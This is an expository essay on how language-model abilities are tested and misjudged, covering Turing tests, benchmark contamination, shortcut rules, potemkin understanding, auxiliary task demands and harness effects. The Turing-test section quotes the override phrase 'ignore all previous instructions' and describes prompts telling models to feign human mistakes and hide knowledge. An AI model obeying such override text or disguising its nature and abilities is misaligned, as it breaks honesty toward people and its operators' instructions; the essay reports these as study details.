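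People can be wrong about their own reasons, but the prompts support the same conclusion. In 2023, Jones and Bergen compared GPT-4 prompts that differed only in how many spelling and grammar mistakes they asked for. In all three comparisons, the prompt that asked for more mistakes succeeded more often, and in the one with the most games the success rate rose from 35% to 50%. The prompt for the 2024 test also told the models not to seem too knowledgeable, especially about mathematics and languages, since a machine can fail the test by showing an ability that it has.

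ELIZA's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the test measures intelligence. In the three-party test, ELIZA won 23% of its games, about the same share as the far more capable GPT-4o won with the plain prompt. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of what people and machines are like. These ideas change over time. In 2024, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, but in the later test such questions were among the least effective, perhaps because the models' training text contains many descriptions of experiences like love and the feeling of wind on the face.

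The evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. In 2023, players were more accurate if they had played more games, or if they said they knew more about language models. Knowledge made no difference in the randomised test. In the three-party test, the number of games completed was related to accuracy among the Prolific participants but not among the students. None of these studies trained people and then tested them. The most accurate interrogators in the three-party test typed nonsense or gave orders such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried this, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

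Raters can also mistake style for substance when they are grading answers rather than guessing who wrote them. In a 2023 paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on answers written by ChatGPT. The resulting models impressed human raters, but their scores on tests of facts and reasoning barely changed. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style without the knowledge behind it. These models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because human ratings alone would have made the training look successful.

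A rater who reads a finished answer also can't ask a follow-up question. Brunet reports on Turing tests in which the judges, either AI models or people reading someone else's conversation, couldn't interact with the participants. Both kinds of judge mistook the machine for the human more often than they would have by guessing.

### Longer tests and tougher judges

Jones and Bergen repeated the three-party test with a limit of fifteen minutes instead of five. All 205 participants came from Prolific, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMA 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Only LLaMA's result can be compared directly with the shorter test, in which it won 65% of its games among Prolific participants. In samples of about 150 games, that drop could easily be due to chance. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little,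 but they still could not reliably pick out the person.

Other recent work is narrower. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) claims a pass in Finnish, in a study that 36 people completed in May 2026. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers of written group discussions were not significantly better at recognising the human ones when the discussions were longer.

The main gap in the evidence is tests of recent models by specialists. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest with expert judges, never awarded its grand prize, but it ended in 2020, before models like GPT-4 existed. Jones and Bergen leave to future work tests that involve experts in AI or psychology and tests that last hours. As of July 2026, Brunet knew of no study in which judges had interacted with an imitation of a particular person for weeks or months.

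### What a pass does show

With the persona, both models did far better than ELIZA in both groups, so gullible judges can't account for the whole result. The instructions were general, and interrogators could ask whatever they liked. A good reply to an unexpected remark had to be something an introverted young person might plausibly say, be consistent with the model's earlier replies, and leave out things such a person wouldn't know. Producing such replies takes some modelling of people, at least in the sense of predicting how they write and what a reader will find natural. Shieber's arithmetic makes it very unlikely that the model was looking up whole conversations in a table.

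Passing is therefore good evidence that a machine can imitate human conversation under the test's conditions and with similar judges. For some purposes, such as befriending strangers online to defraud them, a machine needs little else, so the Turing test measures this danger quite directly. Someone who wants tax advice would learn more from a test that checks whether the machine's answers are correct.

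## How can a model give right answers without the ability the test was meant to measure?

A model can reach right answers by a method that works only on questions like those in the test. A tester who checks facts and calculations won't be fooled by a confident style, but could still mistake these right answers for evidence of the ability being tested.

### Questions from the training text

Researchers usually publish their benchmarks on the internet, and developers train language models on text from the internet. A model's training data may therefore include test questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination.

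Suppose a benchmark includes this problem: "A baker sells 48 rolls on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many does she sell altogether?" A model could produce "72" by halving 48 and adding the result to 48, or by recalling the answer because the problem appeared many times in its training data. The answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

If a share c of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right, and it gets a share a of the other questions right, then

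score = c + (1 − c) × a

If 60% of the questions have leaked, a model that answers all of those correctly but can solve only half of the unfamiliar ones scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing more than a thousand new word problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some families of models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Contamination therefore raised some models' scores on GSM8K but didn't explain the best ones.

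### Cues in the answer options

A multiple-choice question might end "A doctor looks inside the ear with an" and offer the options "stethoscope", "otoscope", "thermometer" and "laryngoscope". Only "otoscope" can follow "an", so anyone who knows English grammar can get it right without knowing any medicine.

A blind baseline can detect such cues. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave four language models the answer options from three benchmarks but withheld the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. They found signs that models sometimes inferred the likely question, which is a different skill from answering it.

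### Word-overlap rules

Some shortcuts come from the subject matter of a test. In one well-known example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In ordinary collections of such pairs, the answer is usually yes when the first sentence contains every word of the second, so a model can do well by comparing words and ignoring how they fit together.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen introduced a test called HANS, which includes many pairs of sentences where the first contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply "The actor danced". Google's BERT, then a leading language model, got about 84% of ordinary test pairs right, but on these HANS pairs it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It did very well on the HANS pairs where judging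 by word overlap gives the right answer, so the test's unusual vocabulary can't explain the failures.

BERT did much better after the researchers added similar pairs to its training data. The model was evidently able to learn more than the overlap rule, but little in its original training data required it to. BERT is tiny by current standards, and the result matters now mainly because it shows that a model can score highly while relying on a crude rule.

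### Templates that break

A model may also learn to solve one kind of problem but apply the method too rigidly. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. If the baker sells 50 rolls on Monday, for example, the answer becomes 75, but the method is the same. Most models' scores varied between sets of new versions and were usually lower than on the original problems, though the strongest models' scores fell only slightly.

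Adding irrelevant information lowered scores more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. They may have learned that a number near the end of a word problem usually has to be used, as it does in most school exercises.

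Newer models still have trouble with altered puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on familiar logic puzzles and on slightly changed versions with the same logical structure. Improvements over earlier models were small and often appeared only with the original wording, and the models rarely adapted their reasoning to the changes.

A model can solve a familiar puzzle by reciting the usual solution without working it out. In one old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The farmer has to take the goat first, because the wolf would eat the goat and the goat would eat the cabbage. If instead the wolf eats both goats and cabbages, and the goat eats nothing, the puzzle has the same structure but the farmer has to take the wolf first. Someone reciting the usual solution would take the goat and lose the cabbage. A robot arm makes a similar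 mistake when it replays a learned movement regardless of its instructions.

*PHANTOM RECALL* used puzzles, not school arithmetic, so it isn't a direct retest of *GSM-Symbolic*. It also predates the models of 2026.

### Why an exam that works for people may not work for a model

Many benchmarks use questions from exams written for people, such as medical exams and the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) ask what justifies interpreting a model's score on such an exam in the same way as a person's.

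People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. A haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a teacher can find the misunderstanding with very few questions.

The formal version uses the following terms:

- X is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions or examples of it.
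- An interpretation f gives each item in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*.
- F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set that language models might have.
- A keystone set S is a smallest set of items with this property: if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets every item in the keystone set right must have understood the concept. Suppose that people only ever misunderstand haiku in two ways, believing either that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three-line poem is a haiku. Then one question is enough, because people with either misunderstanding would call a poem of five, eight and five syllables a haiku, and only those who understand the concept would reject it.

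A program could correctly reject a poem that isn't a haiku, but also reject genuine haiku whenever they lack punctuation. It would pass an exam that asked only about that first poem, without understanding what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. A model has it when its interpretation of a concept matches the correct one on every test question but differs elsewhere.

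Keystone exams are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. They are also valid under a weaker condition, that every mistaken interpretation a model might have leads to a wrong answer somewhere in the exam. But nobody has a list of the mistakes models might make, so nobody can check either condition directly.

Even if an exam isn't valid in this sense, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of its questions should score about 95% on another random sample. But the score may not predict how well the model uses the same concepts outside the exam.

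### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem that was missing the last word of the third line. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", in that order. The missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does, but GPT-4o supplied "soft", which sounds more like "frost" and "lost". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

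The full benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a definition was correct, the model went on to three tasks:

1. In classification, it judged whether an example was a genuine case of the concept. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, which guards against contamination.
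2. In generation, it wrote a new example that met extra conditions, such as a story showing two biases but not a third.
3. In editing, it changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, a case of the concept.

A separate measure, incoherence, needs no outside judge. The model writes five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then classifies each one in a new conversation. If a classification contradicts the model's original label, at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

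Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification and incoherence figures so that 1 would mean guessing. The table shows failures as percentages without the doubling, rounded to whole numbers. Guessing would give 50% in the classification and incoherence columns.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
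| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

The incoherence scores don't track the scores in the other columns. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, almost never contradicted itself, yet it failed about half of the editing tasks. GPT-4o contradicted itself sixteen times as often but did better at editing. A model can therefore be consistently wrong about a concept, and checking that its answers agree won't reveal the error. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, contradicted itself in under 2% of cases, but it didn't take the other three tests in the table.

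The researchers also ran an automated test on questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic knowledge. When a model got a question right, it wrote and answered five related questions, then graded its own answers and versions in which it had inserted a subtle mistake. Across nine models, about 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because the test may not count cases where a model misses its own mistake. Treating the figure as a lower bound assumes that every wrong grade reflects a misunderstood concept, but a model might instead overlook a small error in a long answer.

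### Objections to the potemkin study

The most common objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't use. Many students, for example, can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one. This counts against the claim that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers. The researchers anticipated part of this objection and simulated stricter exams, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly before it got credit. This raised later success only modestly. However, success meant getting ten more questions right, which a model that is right 90% of the time would do only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

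A related objection is that nobody can show that a given set of questions is a keystone set. If a student passes and later turns out to be confused, one can always say that the set was not a keystone. This objection succeeds against the strict definition, but the practical argument requires only that P(pass | no ability) be higher for models than for people, so that the same pass is weaker evidence about a model. That difference is quite plausible, because definitions are the sort of text that a model can learn to reproduce from the internet.

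Confirming this would require giving the same tasks to people, and the study has no human scores. It says only that its examples include mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. The lack of human scores is a serious gap because some of the tasks are hard. One asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse), sometimes with no number repeated. A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none of the generation tasks on psychological biases.

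The labels are also a problem. For psychological biases, experts decided by majority vote whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, so some disagreements between the models and the labels may be matters of opinion. The rhyme example has neither problem, but it is only one example.

Finally, the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a retest of this benchmark on later ones. The failure rates therefore shouldn't be quoted as facts about current systems. Those rates don't affect the argument about exams itself, only how much it matters in practice.

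### Judging a sentence and producing one

A later study, *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026), included some newer models and tested whether models that can recognise an appropriate remark can also use that knowledge to produce one. Sieker and Zarrieß call the first role listening and the second speaking.

The study has three tasks. The first uses German political questions that rest on a false assumption, much as "How old is the current king of France?" does. A good speaker rejects the assumption, and a good listener can tell whether someone else's answer rejects it. The second tests the choice between small words, such as "the" and "a" in "the sun" and "a sun". The speaker picks one of two words to fill a gap, while the listener judges a completed sentence. In the third, the speaker completes a logical conclusion with a colour, and the listener says whether a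 conclusion follows.

The small-word task gives the fairest comparison because each role has two possible answers. These are the accuracies of five of its fourteen models:

| Model | Judging | Producing |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |

The older models were better at judging than at producing, while the newest two were better at producing. In either case, testing only one ability would have given a misleading picture of the other. Even on individual items, success at one didn't reliably come with success at the other. GPT-4o produced the right word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly, and for all of those it had judged wrongly.

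A default preference for "a" may explain some of the right answers. Many models were almost always right when the context called for "a", but no better than chance when it called for "the". A model that always writes "a" gets every item that calls for "a" right. Sieker and Zarrieß add that the preceding text in these items contains "a", so the models may be repeating it.

The other two tasks are less convincing evidence of a gap. On one set of false assumptions, Mistral 7B scored 33% as a listener and 2% as a speaker, but the listener chose among three labels, so random guessing would also score about 33%. In the logic task, Llama 8B judged 51% of conclusions correctly and completed only 3%, but guessing true or false at random would score about 50%. Some other low scores reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't read. GPT-5 got everything right in both roles of the logic task, so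 language models don't necessarily have this gap.

Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 children, who generally understood more language than they could produce. A similar gap between judging and producing in a model therefore doesn't show that it lacks understanding. But the gap does make a test of one skill poor evidence of the other, which matters because developers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models.

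### Languages that nobody has spoken

Despite these failures, the preprint *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) argues that models do more than match surface patterns. It tests the strong form of a view named after a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others. In this form, the view is that a model's behaviour can be explained entirely by which words and symbols tend to occur together.

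The researchers invented languages in which following the instructions requires text that would be very unlikely in ordinary writing. They gave the models a description of the rules but no examples of correct output. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model without instruction training, and Qwen3 with and without a reasoning step before it answers.

In the first group of tasks, the model writes a story. The first version asks for ordinary English. The second also asks for English, but the prompt lists letter pairs that are rare in English. In the third, those pairs are the building blocks of a new language, and the model has to write in it. If models only repeated symbols they had just seen, the rare pairs would be about as common in the second version as in the third. In a typical GPT-4o story, they made up 0% of the letter pairs in the first version, 0.2% in the second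 and 57% in the third. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning showed the same pattern. Llama did not use significantly more of the rare pairs when told to write in them than when it had only seen them.

In the second group, the model adds an irrelevant verb to every verb and marks it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also said the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose verbs less similar to the originals. Verbs that appear close together in normal English tend to be related, so the models were moving away from the usual pattern.

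The hardest tasks involve translation between two invented languages. In one task, the first language marks the past with "-qw", the present with "-jx" and the future with "-kz". The second marks the past with "-jx", the present with "-kz" and the future with "-qw", so a model that copies "-qw" from a past-tense sentence produces a future-tense one. This task has about fifteen such rules. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and some translations matched it exactly.

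Another translation task has about seventeen rules, and the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. Only Qwen with reasoning did well, with a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and OLMo's and Llama's were zero.

Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the successes. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the phrases, in unrelated contexts.

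The translation results are the strongest part of the study, because a model has to keep track of who did what and when while nearly every symbol changes. The story results are weaker evidence, since a model could fill a page with the listed letter pairs without giving them any meaning. But repetition alone can't explain why it used them in one version and not the other. The researchers claim only that some abstraction of meaning takes place, not that models reason or understand as people do.

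This is compatible with the potemkin results, because Zimmerman and colleagues needed some successes that surface patterns can't explain, while Mancoridis and colleagues counted how often models failed. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which could follow an invented rule but also put a rhyme in the wrong place. If understanding means correct use across varied situations, GPT-4o partly understood both the rule and rhyme.

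Zimmerman and colleagues use their results to question standard benchmarks. OLMo, for instance, scores 87.6% on GSM8K but showed no detectable success on the hardest translation task. They propose that either the two tests measure different abilities or benchmarks like GSM8K don't always require the reasoning they are meant to measure. They prefer the second explanation and cite *GSM-Symbolic* in support. But their analysis suggests another reason for OLMo's failure. Models did worst when they had to write in unfamiliar symbols, even when the rules were simple. OLMo may have been able to work out some of the relationships in the sentence but not to write them in numbers and punctuation marks.

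## When does a failed test hide an ability that is there?

OLMo's failure to translate into unfamiliar symbols is weak evidence about whether it had worked out the sentence's meaning. Almost every test has auxiliary demands, which are requirements other than the ability under study. A pupil who can add may fail an arithmetic test because she can't read the small print or writes her answers in the wrong column. When auxiliary demands are heavy, P(pass | ability) is low, so a failure gives little reason to think that the ability is missing.

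### Asking a model and measuring it

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. She can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and tell it to answer 1 or 2. She can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. A model that assigns a higher probability to the first has learned the pattern, even if it can't answer questions about grammar.

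Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared these methods on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models generally did better when tested by comparing probabilities. Models from two of the five families did little better than guessing when they had to answer 1 or 2. Even in next-word prediction, the models generally gave the right word a lower probability when the prompt asked which word was most likely to come next than when they simply continued the passage.

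The gap generally shrank as models got larger. In one OLMo model, the less demanding methods also revealed abilities earlier in training. A researcher who relies on prompts may therefore report that a grammatical ability appears at a certain model size, when smaller models also had the ability but could not handle the question.

Removing a demand can also let a model pass a test without having the ability. Hu and Frank used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they favoured atypical answers much more strongly than either. A forced choice between the two would therefore make these models appear to reason in a way that their own answers don't show.

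These models all dated from 2024 or earlier and had not been trained to follow instructions. Hu and Frank couldn't include models available only through an online service, because the method needs access to detailed probabilities.

### Where does Ed think the keys are?

The probabilities a model assigns to answers also depend on wording. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn tested this with false-belief stories in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed either sees her do it or doesn't. The researchers compared the probabilities of "hall" and "study" after one of two endings, "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". Switching the ending is a nuisance change because it doesn't alter Ed's belief about where the keys are.

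The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the first stage of training. Guessing between the two places would give 50%.

| Model size | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

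The word "thinks" makes the 13-billion model more likely to choose the place where the keys no longer are, which is right in false-belief stories but wrong in true-belief ones. Averaged over both kinds of story, the model got 72% right with "goes to get" and 56% with "thinks". Its higher false-belief score with "thinks" therefore doesn't show that "goes to get" had hidden an ability.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that both people and models tend to attribute an incorrect belief to someone described with a verb like "think". For example, a speaker who knows that Ed is right about where the keys are would usually say that he "knows" where they are, so "thinks" suggests that he is wrong.

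In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues cite the false-belief study as evidence that a model may fail a test because of its answer format but still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns. The study is weak evidence for this because it did not present the stories to the models as questions. Hu and Frank provide better evidence because they compared both methods, asking questions and measuring probabilities, on the same sentences.

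### Giving people and models the same preparation

In the sentence "The dogs that the farmer near the gates feeds bark", the verb "feeds" has to agree with "farmer", although "gates" is closer, and "bark" has to agree with "dogs", eight words earlier. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did.

Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models were given only the sentences. To roughly match the training, he gave models a prompt containing a few examples. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may at first have been no better than chance on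 the hardest structures.

The examples more likely showed the models what kind of text to continue than taught them the grammar. A few sentences are very little material for learning to track nested subjects, and copying is a poor explanation for success at greater depths of nesting. The comparison removes the original evidence that models are worse than people at processing such sentences, though it doesn't establish that they process them in the same way.

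### The charge of anthropocentric bias

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, argues that researchers guard much better against overrating machines than against underrating them, and describes two forms of underrating.

They call one form auxiliary oversight, which is the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. Besides the demands of the task, they discuss limits on how much computation a model can do before it answers. In one example, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and an experimental model has to fill in what it was. The model can repeat an internal processing step as often as the researchers allow. After a few repetitions it prefers "jars", and after more it prefers the correct answer, "glow sticks". A model may also contain a sound general method and a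 cruder one that interferes with it. Similarly, a model that gives wrong directions can still have an accurate internal map of the city.

The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. A model that adds by an unfamiliar procedure can still add, provided the procedure works on new sums. Millière and Rathkopf would not say that a table of memorised sums can add, so they agree with Block about lookup machines.

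The charge is fair against anyone who treats one failure as conclusive. But there are so many possible auxiliary factors that a defender can always find one to blame, and if every failure can be excused, no result can count against the claim of competence. Von Osten, for example, excused his horse's failures by saying that Hans lost respect for questioners who didn't know the answer.

That excuse was useful because it predicted success with any questioner who knew the answer, and Pfungst's trials with blinders proved that prediction wrong. An excuse for a machine's failure is likewise legitimate if it predicts which altered condition will restore success, and success does return under that condition. But the change must not supply the ability itself. A pupil being tested on long multiplication can fairly use pen and paper, but not a calculator. Running the altered test on systems known to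 lack the ability would show whether the change has made the test too easy.

A dispute over analogy puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell whether an aid removes an obstacle or does part of the task being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched people at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used an alphabet in shuffled order, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting places in the alphabet, which models did badly, and reported that a model which could write and run code solved it, as they had predicted. But the code may have done more than remove an obstacle, because people also have to keep track of places in the new alphabet, and doing so may be part of what the puzzle tests.

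### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
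- In Checker Jumping, two colours of checker in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's protector unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

On the smallest versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, accuracy fell to zero for both. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they hadn't reached their length limit. Giving them the procedure for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a basic limit.

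Critics first objected that the answers were too long for the models to write out. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. At roughly ten tokens a move, the list would take over 300,000 tokens, and the models were limited to about 64,000. This is a sound objection to the 15-disk results, but DeepSeek-R1 was already failing most of the time at eight disks, where the 255 moves take only about 2,500 tokens.

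A more interesting version of the objection concerns slips. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect list is

P(perfect list) = p^(2^N − 1)

With p = 0.9933, or about one mistake in 150 moves, the chance of making every move correctly is 43% for seven disks, 18% for eight, 3% for nine and 0.1% for ten. R1 scored 18.2% at eight disks and collapsed at nine. A model that has learned the method but makes an occasional error would therefore be expected to collapse suddenly.

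In a reply to critics, *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that R1 still collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before, when it always chose its most probable next token. This removes random variation, so random sampling didn't cause the failure, though a model can also slip when its most probable token is wrong. Stronger evidence comes from River Crossing with three pairs, which the models also failed. That puzzle takes only 11 moves, so one mistake in 150 moves can't explain the failure.

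*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) changed the answer format by asking several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. It reported "very high accuracy" with under 5,000 tokens. The new format restored success, which satisfies half of the rule. But many textbooks contain programs for this puzzle, so a model could recall one without being able to carry it out. The *Comment* also gives no exact scores and calls the testing preliminary. Alex Lawsen drafted it with Anthropic's Claude Opus and later described it as a joke.

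The *Comment* is more convincing when it argues that a long solution can be easier to find than a short one. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas Blocks World offers many possible moves at each step.

In River Crossing, the researchers also counted failures on impossible puzzles against the models. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs. Removing these puzzles is plainly right, but the models still failed with three pairs.

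Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still failed Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they could solve it a few moves at a time, so the limit on output doesn't fully explain the failures. In River Crossing, the models solved solvable puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The large number of pairs adds little difficulty, because so many pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people. Two pairs can then row over, one pair can row back, and the same steps work for any number of pairs.

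In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system that gave each model call the strategy and the current position, asked for a single move, and took votes among repeated answers. It solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. This is good evidence that the models could carry out the rule one step at a time and that unchecked errors had been the main obstacle. It doesn't show that a model could find the strategy or keep going on its own, because the surrounding software handled both.

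The collapse therefore showed that the models couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of steps without help, but it was poor evidence that they couldn't reason about Tower of Hanoi. The failure on the short river crossing is harder to attribute to the test conditions, since nobody in these exchanges named a condition that restored success on that puzzle. All the models in the dispute date from 2025 or earlier.

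### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

A model's harness is the software that gives it observations, tools and memory. In September 2026, the harness made an unusually large difference to a result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

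The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies everything needed to solve each game, but between moves the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. These are some of the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons:

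| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. At the time, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize then ran its own test of Astra and found a larger gain.

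So the excuse passes the test, at least for the two features combined. ARC Prize's scores don't show how much each one contributed. The 96.7% score with reasoning set to "none" is a reason to doubt that preserved reasoning explains everything, because that setting should leave little reasoning to preserve.

The 99.9% is the right figure for judging whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, since the adapter preserves what the model has learned but supplies no knowledge of the games. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

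Whether memory counts as an auxiliary demand also depends on the claim being made. ARC Prize thinks that a future artificial general intelligence that can learn any skill a person can should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. On that view, deciding what to write down is part of the ability. Harnesses also affect how well general-purpose models navigate buildings, where a robot has to remember which rooms it has seen.

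OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity" on the benchmark. This claim depends on the adapter. With it, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. The human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier, so the comparison is arguably fairer with the adapter.

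ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that people have solved every game between them, not that each person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

### Should I walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question circulated online as proof that language models lack common sense. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that provides access to many models, put the question to 53 of them. His *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that five models chose "drive" in all ten of their runs and 33 never did.

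Opper also had a survey firm ask 10,000 people to choose between the same two options, and only 71.5% chose to drive. The other 2,850 presumably knew that a car can't be washed at a distance, but answered quickly and went by the short distance. Likewise, a single wrong answer from a model doesn't establish that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

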